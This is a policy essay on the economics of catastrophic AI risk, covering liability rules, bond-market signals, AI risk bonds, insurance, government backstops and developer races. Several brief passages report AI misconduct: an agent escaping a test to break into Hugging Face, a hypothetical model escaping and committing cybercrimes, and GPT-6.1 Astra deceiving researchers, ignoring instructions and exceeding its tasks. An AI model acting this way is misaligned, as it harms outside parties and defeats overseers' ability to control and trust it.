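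The company must also be able to pay the larger award. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil proposed combining punitive damages with strict liability and with insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. He wants this system to be the main way of governing AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until regulators arrive. But his system needs new law and some way of estimating the catastrophic risk, so it goes far beyond leaving AI to the courts as they are.

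Hanson proposed a similar rule in *Foom Liability*. He expects that for every runaway AI there will be many near misses, such as systems that try to hide their plans and fail. He would make owners strictly liable for these near misses and charge them more the closer the AI came to running away. His formula is (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ, where *H* is the harm, *M* is a minimum amount, *F* is a multiplier, and *N* is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception, theft, and resistance to the owner's control. With *M* at $10 million and *F* at 2, a $100 million accident with three warning signs would cost the owner $880 million. With all eight, it would cost about $28 billion.

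This rule spares a jury from estimating the chance of catastrophe, but whoever picks *M* and *F* is making that estimate. In a forum reply also called *foom liability*, the writer at first took Hanson's rule for a near-total ban on human-level AI, but on reflection preferred it to a pause and suggested that the most ambitious laboratories insure themselves for $10 billion to $100 billion. Both reactions are reasonable, because a company that has to pay the full expected cost of a very large risk may decide the project is not worth doing.

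### Prices when nobody collects

Investors lose money when a company they own causes a disaster, so they might push it to be careful even where courts cannot. But limited liability means shareholders lose at most what they paid for their shares. Their losses therefore stop at the same $3 billion as the company's.

Extinction poses a different problem, because no investor would be alive to collect on a bet that it will happen. A contract that pays $1 billion if AI kills everyone is worthless today, even to a buyer who is sure that it will happen. An investor who expects a disaster can bet against an AI company's shares, but the bet pays only if the shares fall while markets still exist. Extinction would also wipe out every other investment, so the risk of it is no reason to prefer a factory or a government bond to shares in an AI company. Share prices can therefore be high whether the chance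 of extinction is zero or 10%.

*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by a free-market economist, argues that AI risk combines several weaknesses of markets, because the harm would be global, delayed and disputed while the profits are immediate. A reader added that the kind of bargaining Coase described, here between developers and everyone else, requires property rights, which a hostile AI that took control would not respect.

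If an AI catastrophe killed everyone, executives and shareholders would die too, so they bear some of the risk themselves. But suppose an executive would accept a 1% risk of death for $100,000 and stands to gain $5 million from releasing a model that carries that risk. The executive would release it without counting the same risk to everyone else.

Disasters that people would survive are hard to price because nobody knows the odds. Martin Weitzman examined this problem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). People who learn about a danger from limited experience cannot be sure how extreme it can get, so they have to allow for outcomes far beyond anything they have seen. The probability of these outcomes can fall slowly as they get worse, which statisticians call a *fat tail*.

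Suppose a disaster ten times larger is only five times less likely. A 2% chance of losing $10 billion adds $200 million to the expected loss, a 0.4% chance of losing $100 billion adds $400 million, and a 0.08% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $800 million. The total depends mostly on the largest disaster included in the estimate.

The world's wealth limits how much money people can lose, but Weitzman measured losses in welfare, and a lost dollar reduces welfare more as people get poorer. In his model, expected welfare losses have no limit, a result he called the dismal theorem. He did not think anyone should follow it literally. He suggested capping the loss using the value people put on their own lives, and showed that the answer then depends heavily on the cap. The climate economist William Nordhaus objected that the theorem assumes people would give up almost anything to avoid an extremely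 small chance of ruin, and that nobody behaves this way.

Nordhaus's objection is a good reason not to stop AI development over every imaginable danger, especially since forgoing a medical breakthrough could also be a disaster. Weitzman's argument is still a problem for private pricing, because two well-informed investors can choose different cut-offs and reach very different prices. The legal scholar Noam Kolt wants cost-benefit analysis of AI rules to give more weight to worst-case outcomes. That is sensible, but officials would still have to decide how much more.

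### What bond markets reveal

Interest rates are one price that should respond even to the risk of extinction. People who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that if investors expected either outcome, long-term interest rates would be high after inflation.

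In a simple version of Chow and his coauthors' model, the interest rate equals people's impatience plus the annual chance of extinction plus expected economic growth, so a 1% annual risk of extinction adds one percentage point. Using inflation-protected bonds from many countries, they found that interest rates were higher where forecasters expected faster growth. Their evidence on extinction risk was thinner, and included studies that found that people who feared nuclear war saved less.

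At the end of 2022, thirty-year US government bonds paid only about 1.6% above inflation. From this, Chow and his coauthors concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI, whether good or disastrous, within thirty years. The rate had risen to roughly 2.5% by 2025, but large government deficits could also explain the increase.

Their conclusion is much stronger against near-certainty than against a modest risk. Suppose growth jumps from 2% to 30% for the last ten of the next thirty years. If investors were sure of this, the thirty-year interest rate would rise by about eight percentage points. If they thought it 10% likely, the rate would rise by only about a third of a point. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years would also add about a third of a point. Rates move that much for ordinary reasons, so they could look much the same whether investors took a 10% chance of extinction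 seriously or ignored it.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured how American bond yields moved around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If each release made investors expect explosive growth or extinction, yields should have risen. On average, long-term yields on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected bonds and corporate bonds fell and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi interpret this as investors expecting slower consumption growth, thinking extreme outcomes less likely, or both.

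The method separates the effect of AI from slow trends such as government debt, but it relies on a limited number of releases, and investors were also hearing about inflation and central bank decisions in the same weeks. A release also moves prices only if it surprises people. If investors had expected a better model, yields could fall after a release even if investors still thought AI was very dangerous.

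These studies find little sign of AI catastrophe in bond prices. That could mean that the risk is small, that investors are mistaken, or that prices respond too weakly to tell, so the studies do not show that markets underprice the risk. Investors can be slow to react. American shares reached a record high on 19 February 2020, four weeks after China locked down Wuhan. Anyone who thinks the market is wrong about AI can bet on rising interest rates and may profit before any disaster, but might have to wait many years for other investors to agree. For someone who trusts the market, these results are fair evidence against a confident forecast of imminent transformation, but they provide no reassurance about a risk of 1% or even 10%.

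The case that companies take too little care rests on the gap between what a company can lose and the damage it can cause, and on evidence such as Boomhower's that companies respond when that gap closes. It therefore does not depend on bond prices.

### Spending without a market price

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated the value of safety from the choices people make about smaller risks, rather than from asset prices. American estimates, based on evidence such as the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, suggest that people value avoiding a one-in-a-million chance of death at about $10. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000, more than a year's economic output per person.

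Jones calculated that if the risk would arrive over ten years and spending could eliminate it, spending about 10% of national income a year for that decade could be worthwhile. He compared this with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Spending would probably remove only part of the AI risk, so he also modelled how effective it might be. He found support for spending at least 1% of national income a year, or about $300 billion in the United States, even if people care nothing about future generations.

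The probabilities in the calculation come from expert opinion, because there are no past AI extinctions to estimate them from. Nobody knows how much an extra billion dollars would reduce the risk either, and if it would barely reduce it, the right amount to spend is close to zero. Values of life estimated from small risks at work may not apply to a 1% chance that everybody dies.

Even if these estimates are far off, the private incentive to reduce the risk is weak. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would be worth about $34 trillion to 340 million Americans, at $100,000 each. A developer worth $3 trillion would save 1% of its value from the same cut, or $30 billion, which is less than a thousandth as much.

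### Bonds that pay out when an AI goes rogue

One proposal would put a price on these risks with *AI risk bonds*, modelled on the catastrophe bonds that insurers sell to cover hurricanes. A developer sells the bonds to investors, and a separate account holds their money. If the AI system causes a defined kind of harm, the money goes to the victims. Otherwise the investors get it back with interest.

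Suppose the AI company had to sell $10 billion of these bonds for a year. Investors who knew the risk would want about $200 million to cover their expected losses without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The $40 million safeguard would save the company $100 million, so the company would buy it despite having only $3 billion of its own. The $10 billion would also be available to compensate victims.

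The company would not sell the bonds voluntarily, for the same reason it would not insure itself. It expects to lose $60 million without them, but would spend at least $140 million with them, including the safeguard. The incentive also disappears if investors cannot tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk. The proposal relies on accredited auditors to rate how well each developer manages its risks, but the auditors would again have to judge methods without any disasters to count.

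Each developer would also write its own definition of a disaster. Investors lose their money only when that definition is met, so a narrow one suits them. Supporters expect investors to demand more interest when the definition is weak or too narrow, but in the supporters' model a narrow definition lowers the interest rate. A developer could pay very little for bonds that almost never compensate anyone.

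In 2017 the World Bank sold bonds to fund pandemic relief. The payout depended on detailed conditions about deaths and the spread of disease. The bonds paid out about $196 million during Covid-19, but only in April 2020, when the virus had already reached most of the world.

Buyers like hurricane bonds partly because a hurricane has little effect on the rest of their investments. A major AI disaster would probably bring down technology shares too, so investors would want a higher return on bonds that covered one. They would also lend only a limited amount, since the whole catastrophe bond market was worth only about $50 billion in 2025. The bonds could still work for accidents that cause a few billion dollars of damage and that outsiders can verify, such as a long shutdown of a payment system. Even then, a law would have to force developers to issue them, and someone other than the developer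 would have to define which accidents count.

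## Insurers as private regulators

Insurance could give a company the incentives that disaster bonds struggle to provide, because an insurer can inspect the company, charge it less for taking care and refuse to cover it if it is reckless. Suppose a law requires the AI company in the running example to carry $10 billion of liability cover. As with the bonds, the $40 million safeguard cuts the expected payout from $200 million to $100 million. An insurer that can verify the safeguard can cut the premium by about $100 million, so the company buys it. If the insurer can't verify it, the premium is the same either way and the company skips the safeguard.

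Judgment-proof companies would not buy this cover by choice, so the law has to require it, as it does for cars. Massachusetts required drivers to carry liability insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed.

### When insurance makes a company more careful

Insurance can also make a company less careful, through moral hazard. An uninsured, strictly liable company with $5 billion would buy the safeguard, because doing so cuts its expected damages by $50 million. If the same company has $10 billion of cover from an insurer that can't tell whether it has the safeguard, buying the safeguard saves it nothing, so insurance raises the chance of disaster from 1% to 2%.

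Insurers limit this problem by leaving part of the loss with the customer. If the AI company must pay the first $3 billion itself, the safeguard cuts its expected losses by $30 million, regardless of what the insurer knows. A fully informed insurer would also cut the premium on the other $7 billion of cover by $70 million, but the company needs only a little over $10 million of that discount to make the safeguard worth buying. An insurer with quite poor information could therefore still get the company to buy the safeguard, as long as the company would actually have the $3 billion when the disaster happens.

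Cristian Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates. This can happen only if something, such as inability to pay, was already leading companies to take too little care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI systems. AIUC did not fund the research, but it would gain if governments adopted Trout's proposal for compulsory cover.

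Insurers can also reduce losses without changing premiums. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and most state and local governments have since adopted privately written fire and building codes such as the association's. Car insurers set up a research institute in 1959 whose crash-test ratings influenced how manufacturers design cars. Safety research is a public good, and an insurer may have more reason to pay for it than its customers do. In the earlier example, five developers would each save $20 million from a shared $40 million technique, and none would pay for it. An insurer that covered all five would save $100 million in claims, so it could fund the technique alone. If five competing insurers each covered one developer, each would save only $20 million, and none would pay for it.

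Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of damage to outsiders, and the least for ordinary harm to customers. Customers already push companies to fix the faults they notice, so an insurer has less to add. Trout's examples of these large accidents, published in December 2025, include a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, though they did far less damage.

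Rare accidents also suit insurers because companies tend to ignore them. Managers often leave their jobs within a few years, and people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero. The developer most willing to race ahead may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred, so they have to consider such events. Trout finds little sign that the largest AI developers are unable to pay for the damage they might do, and bases the case for insurance mainly on competition, overconfidence and underfunded safety research. That finding seems right for losses of a few billion dollars, but not for a $1 trillion disaster.

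Insurance is also limited by how much commercial cover one firm can obtain, which Trout puts at roughly $20 billion at most. In the earlier fat-tail example, disasters of $10 billion, $100 billion and $1 trillion had a combined expected loss of $1.4 billion, but an insurer whose cover stopped at $20 billion would expect to pay only $296 million. The premium would therefore reflect about a fifth of the expected loss.

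Even cover below that limit could be expensive, because the insurer must have the money available to pay claims. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting $10 billion at risk, that adds $500 million to the annual premium, whether or not the company is careful. Insurers usually keep this cost down by using the same capital to back many unrelated risks, which is hard to do with a handful of AI developers.

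Trout therefore recommends requiring developers to insure only against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer or a *mutual*, an insurer owned by its customers. Trout would bar them from using a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent, to meet the requirement, because a captive is not independent enough to check on its parent.

### The record of cyber insurance

The closest precedent is insurance against data breaches and other cyberattacks, which also covered a fast-changing technology with few records of past losses. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue from the history of cyber insurance that insurers are unlikely to make AI companies safer. Cyber insurers competed by offering low prices and broad cover. They asked customers for few security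 measures and enforced those inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

An insurer can also cut its losses without making anyone safer. After a security breach, some insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the breached company, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. This strengthened the company's defence in court, but the company learned less about how the attackers got in. For the same reason, an AI developer's insurer might want the developer to keep few records of an escaped agent.

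In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, a post on the Institute for Law & AI's website, Trout (2026) replies to Schwarcz and Wolff. Trout accepts the complaint about lawyers and wants disclosure laws to deal with it, but thinks cyber insurers have learned from their mistakes. Many now scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual questionnaire, and they have agreed to require basic controls such as a second login step. Trout adds that AI is easier to test than nuclear reactors were, since an insurer can pay experts to attack a live AI system quite cheaply.

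*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, is more positive still. It credits cyber insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at countless companies. But requiring companies to install security controls doesn't show that breaches became rarer, and neither side offers a comparison as good as Boomhower's study of Texas oil drillers, where accidents fell after insurance became compulsory. Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable. That shows insurers charge enough overall, which they can do even if their customers stay careless.

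Trout's best reply is that even crude prices discourage risky projects. Without insurance, the company with $3 billion would release the product without the safeguard if it expected to earn more than $60 million. If an insurer charged every developer $200 million, the company would release the product only if it expected to earn more than that. But this flat price would also block some worthwhile products. The company would cancel a product that earns $150 million, even though releasing it with the safeguard would leave $10 million after subtracting $40 million for the safeguard and $100 million of expected harm.

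The two sides agree that the market lacks information. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require standardised data on AI incidents. Trout also wants transparency laws, and would make developers liable for catastrophes without proof of negligence, so that insurers work on preventing accidents instead of on legal defences. Trout's model is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for injuries at work. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Machinery and working conditions also changed in those years, so insurers deserve only part of the credit.

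### What insurers sold in 2026

Many business policies predate generative AI and don't mention it. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that this silence could lead to disputes over claims. In a dispute over a similar gap, a Delaware judge ruled in February 2026 that more than 20 insurers had no duty to defend Meta against thousands of claims over social media addiction. Chatbot makers face lawsuits like these.

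Insurers have started to exclude AI from policies that previously did not mention it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a September report from a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 insurance groups that had filed to exclude AI from their policies. State insurance commissioners had approved over 80% of these requests. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose its cover because an opposing lawyer alleged that it had used AI. AIG said it had no current plans to use its exclusion, so the filings are better evidence of what insurers may do than of what they have done.

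CSIS also reproduces a chart showing whether eight kinds of business insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Cover is available in 13 of the 112 combinations, limited in 9 and excluded in 90. The chart makes insurers' retreat look larger than it is, because each kind of insurance normally covers only a few kinds of loss. For example, a policy against hacking would not normally cover discrimination in hiring, but employment policies still cover discrimination by AI hiring tools.

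The report argues that insurers have become the main regulator of AI in American business, and that they regulate mostly by withdrawing cover. It says that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure. This overstates the effect on AI developers, who have kept operating with cover worth far less than the claims against them. Withdrawing cover also has mixed effects on safety. A large business without cover has more reason to be careful, because it would bear the whole loss. A small one may have little to lose either way, and its victims would have no insurer to pay them.

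Specialist insurers have started to fill the gap in cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has since 2018 sold policies that pay when an AI system makes more errors than agreed. Armilla offers up to $25 million of cover for failures such as invented answers. AIUC offers up to $50 million, but only if the customer passes a safety certification with outside testing every quarter. AIUC comes closest to acting as a private regulator, though its requirements apply only to businesses that choose to buy its cover.

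The most capable developers can buy more cover, but still so little that it does almost nothing to prevent catastrophes. OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for AI risks by October 2025. If an insurer would pay only $300 million in the $10 billion disaster, the safeguard lowers its expected payout by $3 million. The insurer would then have no reason to offer a discount near the $40 million that the company needs, even if it could observe the safeguard perfectly.

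When Anthropic filed to sell its shares on 26 October 2026, it warned that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*). It also said that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings, partly to avoid being sued by shareholders later, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is better evidence of a shortage of cover, because it is an actual loss that insurance had not fully paid for (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

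Insurers are reluctant to cover AI risks partly because one AI failure can harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses that each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about 100 claims and will almost never see more than 130, so $130 million is nearly always enough. If all the businesses rely on one model and lose money together when it fails, the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. The average cost is $100 million in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $10 billion to be sure it can pay.

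Insurers also lack records of AI incidents. CSIS proposes a federal database modelled on the one for American aviation, where pilots report near misses in return for anonymity and some protection from penalties. A database would help insurers price frequent errors, such as a chatbot misquoting a refund policy. It would help much less with $10 billion disasters, although reports of near misses might show which companies come close to one.

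CSIS also recommends licensed verifiers, like those in the Ohio bill, so that insurers can see what they are covering. Fathom, which developed this idea, paid for the CSIS report. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think the worry about AI cover will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that existing policies cover some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to grow, as one did for cyberattacks. The cyber insurance market took about twenty years to mature, and Schwarcz and Wolff complain that insurers never taught their customers much about security.

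### Government backstops

When private insurers won't cover a risk that a government wants companies to take, the government can offer a *backstop*, a public promise to cover losses above what private insurers will pay. The United States did this for nuclear power in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, though the two schemes divide losses differently. The attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Building projects stalled because lenders required that coverage.

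| | Nuclear accidents | Terrorist attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Private insurance of about $500 million per site | The victim's insurer, up to 20% of its yearly premiums for the relevant business policies |
| Who pays next | The owners of all reactors, up to about $160 million per reactor | The federal government pays 80% of the rest and the insurer 20% |
| Limit | About $16 billion in total | $100 billion a year |
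| Beyond the limit | Congress decides what to do | Neither the government nor the insurers must pay |

The nuclear scheme began with a federal promise to pay, but Congress later replaced most of that promise with the owners' shared fund, partly because owners who expect a public rescue take less care. The fund has never had to pay. Insurers covered the claims of about $71 million from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

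Sharing the bill for an accident gives each reactor owner a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, the power companies set up an institute that inspects every nuclear plant. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how the institute once helped force out a company's chief executive by taking warnings he had ignored to his board and the federal regulator. Serious incidents at American reactors have since fallen by more than 90%. The federal regulator also licenses and inspects every reactor, so nobody can say how much of the fall is due to insurers or the institute.

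The nuclear record also suggests that insurers can price rare disasters. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of a reactor's operation, while a government study estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be roughly right.

### Applying the backstops to AI

A July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI and the RAND Corporation outlines an AI version of the nuclear scheme, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared such a fund equally and one of them caused the $10 billion disaster, private insurance would pay $500 million and each of the six would pay about $1.6 billion of the rest.

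The safeguard then saves the company that buys it only about $21 million ($5 million on its premium and $16 million on its share of the fund). The company will not spend $40 million for that. But its five rivals would save $79 million between them, so they have a strong reason to insist that it buy the safeguard. The scheme works only if they can inspect the company and make it act.

Sharing methods is harder for AI companies than for power companies. Most nuclear plants belonged to utilities that served separate regions and had little to lose by showing each other their methods. AI developers compete for the same customers, so they would be reluctant to let rivals see how their models work. An independent mutual insurer could inspect each developer and keep its secrets. Trout notes that insurers are already exempt from much of federal competition law, though they can't use the exemption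 to boycott a company.

The terrorism scheme would give weaker incentives. Suppose the AI company's insurer must pay the first $1 billion of the disaster and 20% of the remaining $9 billion, which comes to $2.8 billion. The safeguard saves the insurer $28 million, which is too little to fund a discount that covers the safeguard's cost. The government would save $72 million, but the terrorism scheme charges no premium in advance, so the government can't offer a discount. The government can recover some of its costs later through a surcharge on business policies, but customers pay it whether or not they are careful. Trout cites evidence that the scheme has made American insurers less careful than those in comparable countries, and CSIS prefers the nuclear model for similar reasons.

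A government backstop might still be better than none. After a large disaster, a government would probably compensate victims or rescue an important industry anyway, and companies that expect this already have less reason to be careful. With an explicit backstop, the government can charge companies for the protection and require them to carry private insurance first.

CSIS also notes that the government knows where every reactor is and that a reactor accident happens in one place, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses that use it in different ways. Officials would have to decide whether these losses added up to a single disaster. Similarly, after the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck spent years in court over whether its insurers could refuse a $1.4 billion claim by calling the attack an act of war. CSIS therefore wants Congress to define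 an AI catastrophe in advance and to wait for loss data before committing any money.

The size of the liability cap is also disputed. Trout's 2024 proposal would make developers alone liable for AI catastrophes, up to a cap, and require them to insure. Trout argues that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make developers build less AI, but not build it more carefully. Building less may be the right response if a project's expected harm exceeds its benefits. Commercial insurance is available only up to about $20 billion per firm, so with a $200 billion cap, the other $180 billion would still have to come from another source.

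Compulsory insurance also gives insurers the power to ban developers. If one specialised insurer covers the whole industry, as Trout proposes, any developer it turns away has to stop. That is the strongest pressure an insurer can apply, but it would leave a public decision to a private company. If the insurer refused every developer, the government would have to choose between halting the industry and covering the risk itself, the option it chose for nuclear power and terrorism.

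## Competition between developers

Strict liability and compulsory insurance can at best make a company pay for all the harm it causes. The company may still skip precautions if taking them means losing business to a rival. Suppose the AI company in the running example is strictly liable and can pay in full, but the $40 million safeguard now delays its release by three months. During the delay, a rival launches a similar product and wins customers who would have brought the company $150 million in profit. The safeguard then costs the company $190 million and saves it only $100 million in expected damages, so the company skips it.

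The cost to society stays near $40 million, because the $150 million only changed hands. This assumes the rival serves those customers equally well. If its product is worse, or if nobody else has one ready, the customers lose too and the delay costs society more.

Liability alone could solve this problem only if *s* exceeded 190%, meaning that the company expected to pay for nearly twice the harm. The company would still buy the safeguard, however, if the delay cost it less than $60 million in lost business.

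The rival faces the same choice. The table shows what each company gains or loses compared with neither buying the safeguard, assuming that customers keep paying for the old products if both delay.

| | Rival buys the safeguard | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys the safeguard | Each gains $60 million | Company loses $90 million, rival gains $150 million |
| Company skips it | Company gains $150 million, rival loses $90 million | No change |

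Each company does better by skipping the safeguard, whatever the other does. Both therefore skip it, although each would gain $60 million if both bought it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A company may therefore sincerely want a rule that forces both to buy the safeguard, even though it would not buy it alone.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A winner that chose 0.7 therefore has a 30% chance of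 causing a disaster.

A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The term *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *d*, its chance of winning rises by *d*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *e* times the safety level, because the prize exists only if the AI works. But the team also adds *d* to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it wins. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at a safety level of *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, they choose complete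 safety.

When more teams compete, each takes fewer precautions, because it expects to win less often and so has less to lose from a riskier AI. The next table gives the chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2. A *μ* of 2 means that teams' skills can differ by up to twice what a team would gain by dropping every precaution.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
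| Their own skill only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

Information about teams' skill makes the race more dangerous because it helps them judge when cutting safety would be to their advantage. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a strong team does the same to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close. When every team's skill is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

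Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With enmity (*e*) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (*μ*) at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Knowing every team's skill can also be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity and the importance of skill are both low.

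Armstrong and colleagues modelled knowledge of how capable each team is, whereas the disclosure laws in California and New York mostly concern safety frameworks and accidents. Their result about information is therefore not an argument against those laws.

The model is too optimistic about companies in one respect. Its teams take large risks even though each suffers the full disaster, like a strictly liable company that can pay, whereas real companies can leave part of the damage to others. The model is too pessimistic in assuming a single finish line. Companies have released one AI model after another, and a company that comes second still earns money. But executives and politicians may act as if there were a finish line. Pringle quotes President Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

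A later paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020) by The Anh Han and colleagues, found that the effects of risk-taking depend on how long the race lasts. If a team can win quickly, those that ignore safety win at society's expense. In a long race, this happens only under some conditions. Under others, society would gain if teams took more risks, because caution delays the benefits. The paper concluded that regulating every kind of AI race in the same way could backfire.

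Suppose the two companies in the running example face the same choice at every release, and each buys the safeguard only as long as the other does. A company that skips the safeguard while the other buys it earns $150 million once and nothing afterwards, while cooperating earns each company $60 million per release. Cooperation pays if, after each release, the companies think there is at least a 60% chance of another like it. Two companies can therefore restrain each other without any law if they expect to compete for years and each can see what the other does, but not if they expect the next model to settle the contest.

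### Research and reputation that companies share

A safeguard at least protects the company that installs it, but the results of safety research spread to its competitors. In the earlier example, five companies each declined to pay $40 million for a technique that would save each of them $20 million. Competition gives them another reason to decline. If one company pays for the technique and publishes it, its four rivals get the same protection and have $40 million more than it does to spend on the race. It could keep the technique secret, but then its rivals' products would stay more dangerous.

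Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes an opposing force, which he calls the Race to the Top. Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt. When recruits join because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

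This is plausible where skilled researchers are scarce and can see how a company behaves. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story, and companies also copy safety research for commercial reasons. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI systems on people's judgments of their behaviour. They meant it partly as safety research, and rivals adopted it after it helped make ChatGPT useful. Companies would not have this commercial reason to copy a technique that only made a rare disaster less likely.

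AI companies also share a reputation. Suppose a disaster at any one of five companies would turn the public against all of them and cost each one $5 billion in future profit. A safeguard that cuts one company's risk by one percentage point would then save that company $50 million in expected profit and save its four rivals $200 million in total, which the company has no reason to count.

Such losses do spread in other industries. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects*, by Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, found that during the wave of American toy recalls in 2007, Christmas sales of infant and preschool toys fell by about a quarter even at manufacturers that had recalled nothing. A scandal can also help rivals, as when downloads of Claude rose after OpenAI's agreement with the US military. AI companies are more likely to suffer together if customers cannot tell which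 of them are safe, or if governments respond with rules for all of them. Each company then has a reason to watch the others, as the owners of nuclear plants did after Three Mile Island.

### Companies that slowed down alone

Bessent's remark that AI companies can slow down whenever they like is legally correct, since nothing requires a company to release a model. Two events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that it is sometimes true in practice too.

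OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which could handle more complex tasks with less human help, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. It cancelled the release, and its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). In the tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026).

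This is good evidence that a company can hold back a finished product in the middle of a race, but weaker evidence that it would do so at great cost. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so its customers already had something new. By November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra. The faults, such as ignoring instructions, were also ones that paying customers would notice and dislike, so ordinary customer pressure could explain much of the decision.

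Anthropic has delayed training its next model and asked for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). Pressure from customers is less likely to explain a delay in training, because customers never see an unfinished model. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a large part of its lead for the sake of its mission. But *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes Anthropic as currently winning the AI race, and in the race model a team with a larger lead takes more precautions. Anthropic's restraint is therefore weak evidence of what a company in third place would do.

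Both decisions also came while Congress, the White House and several states were considering rules, so neither shows how companies would behave if they expected no regulation.

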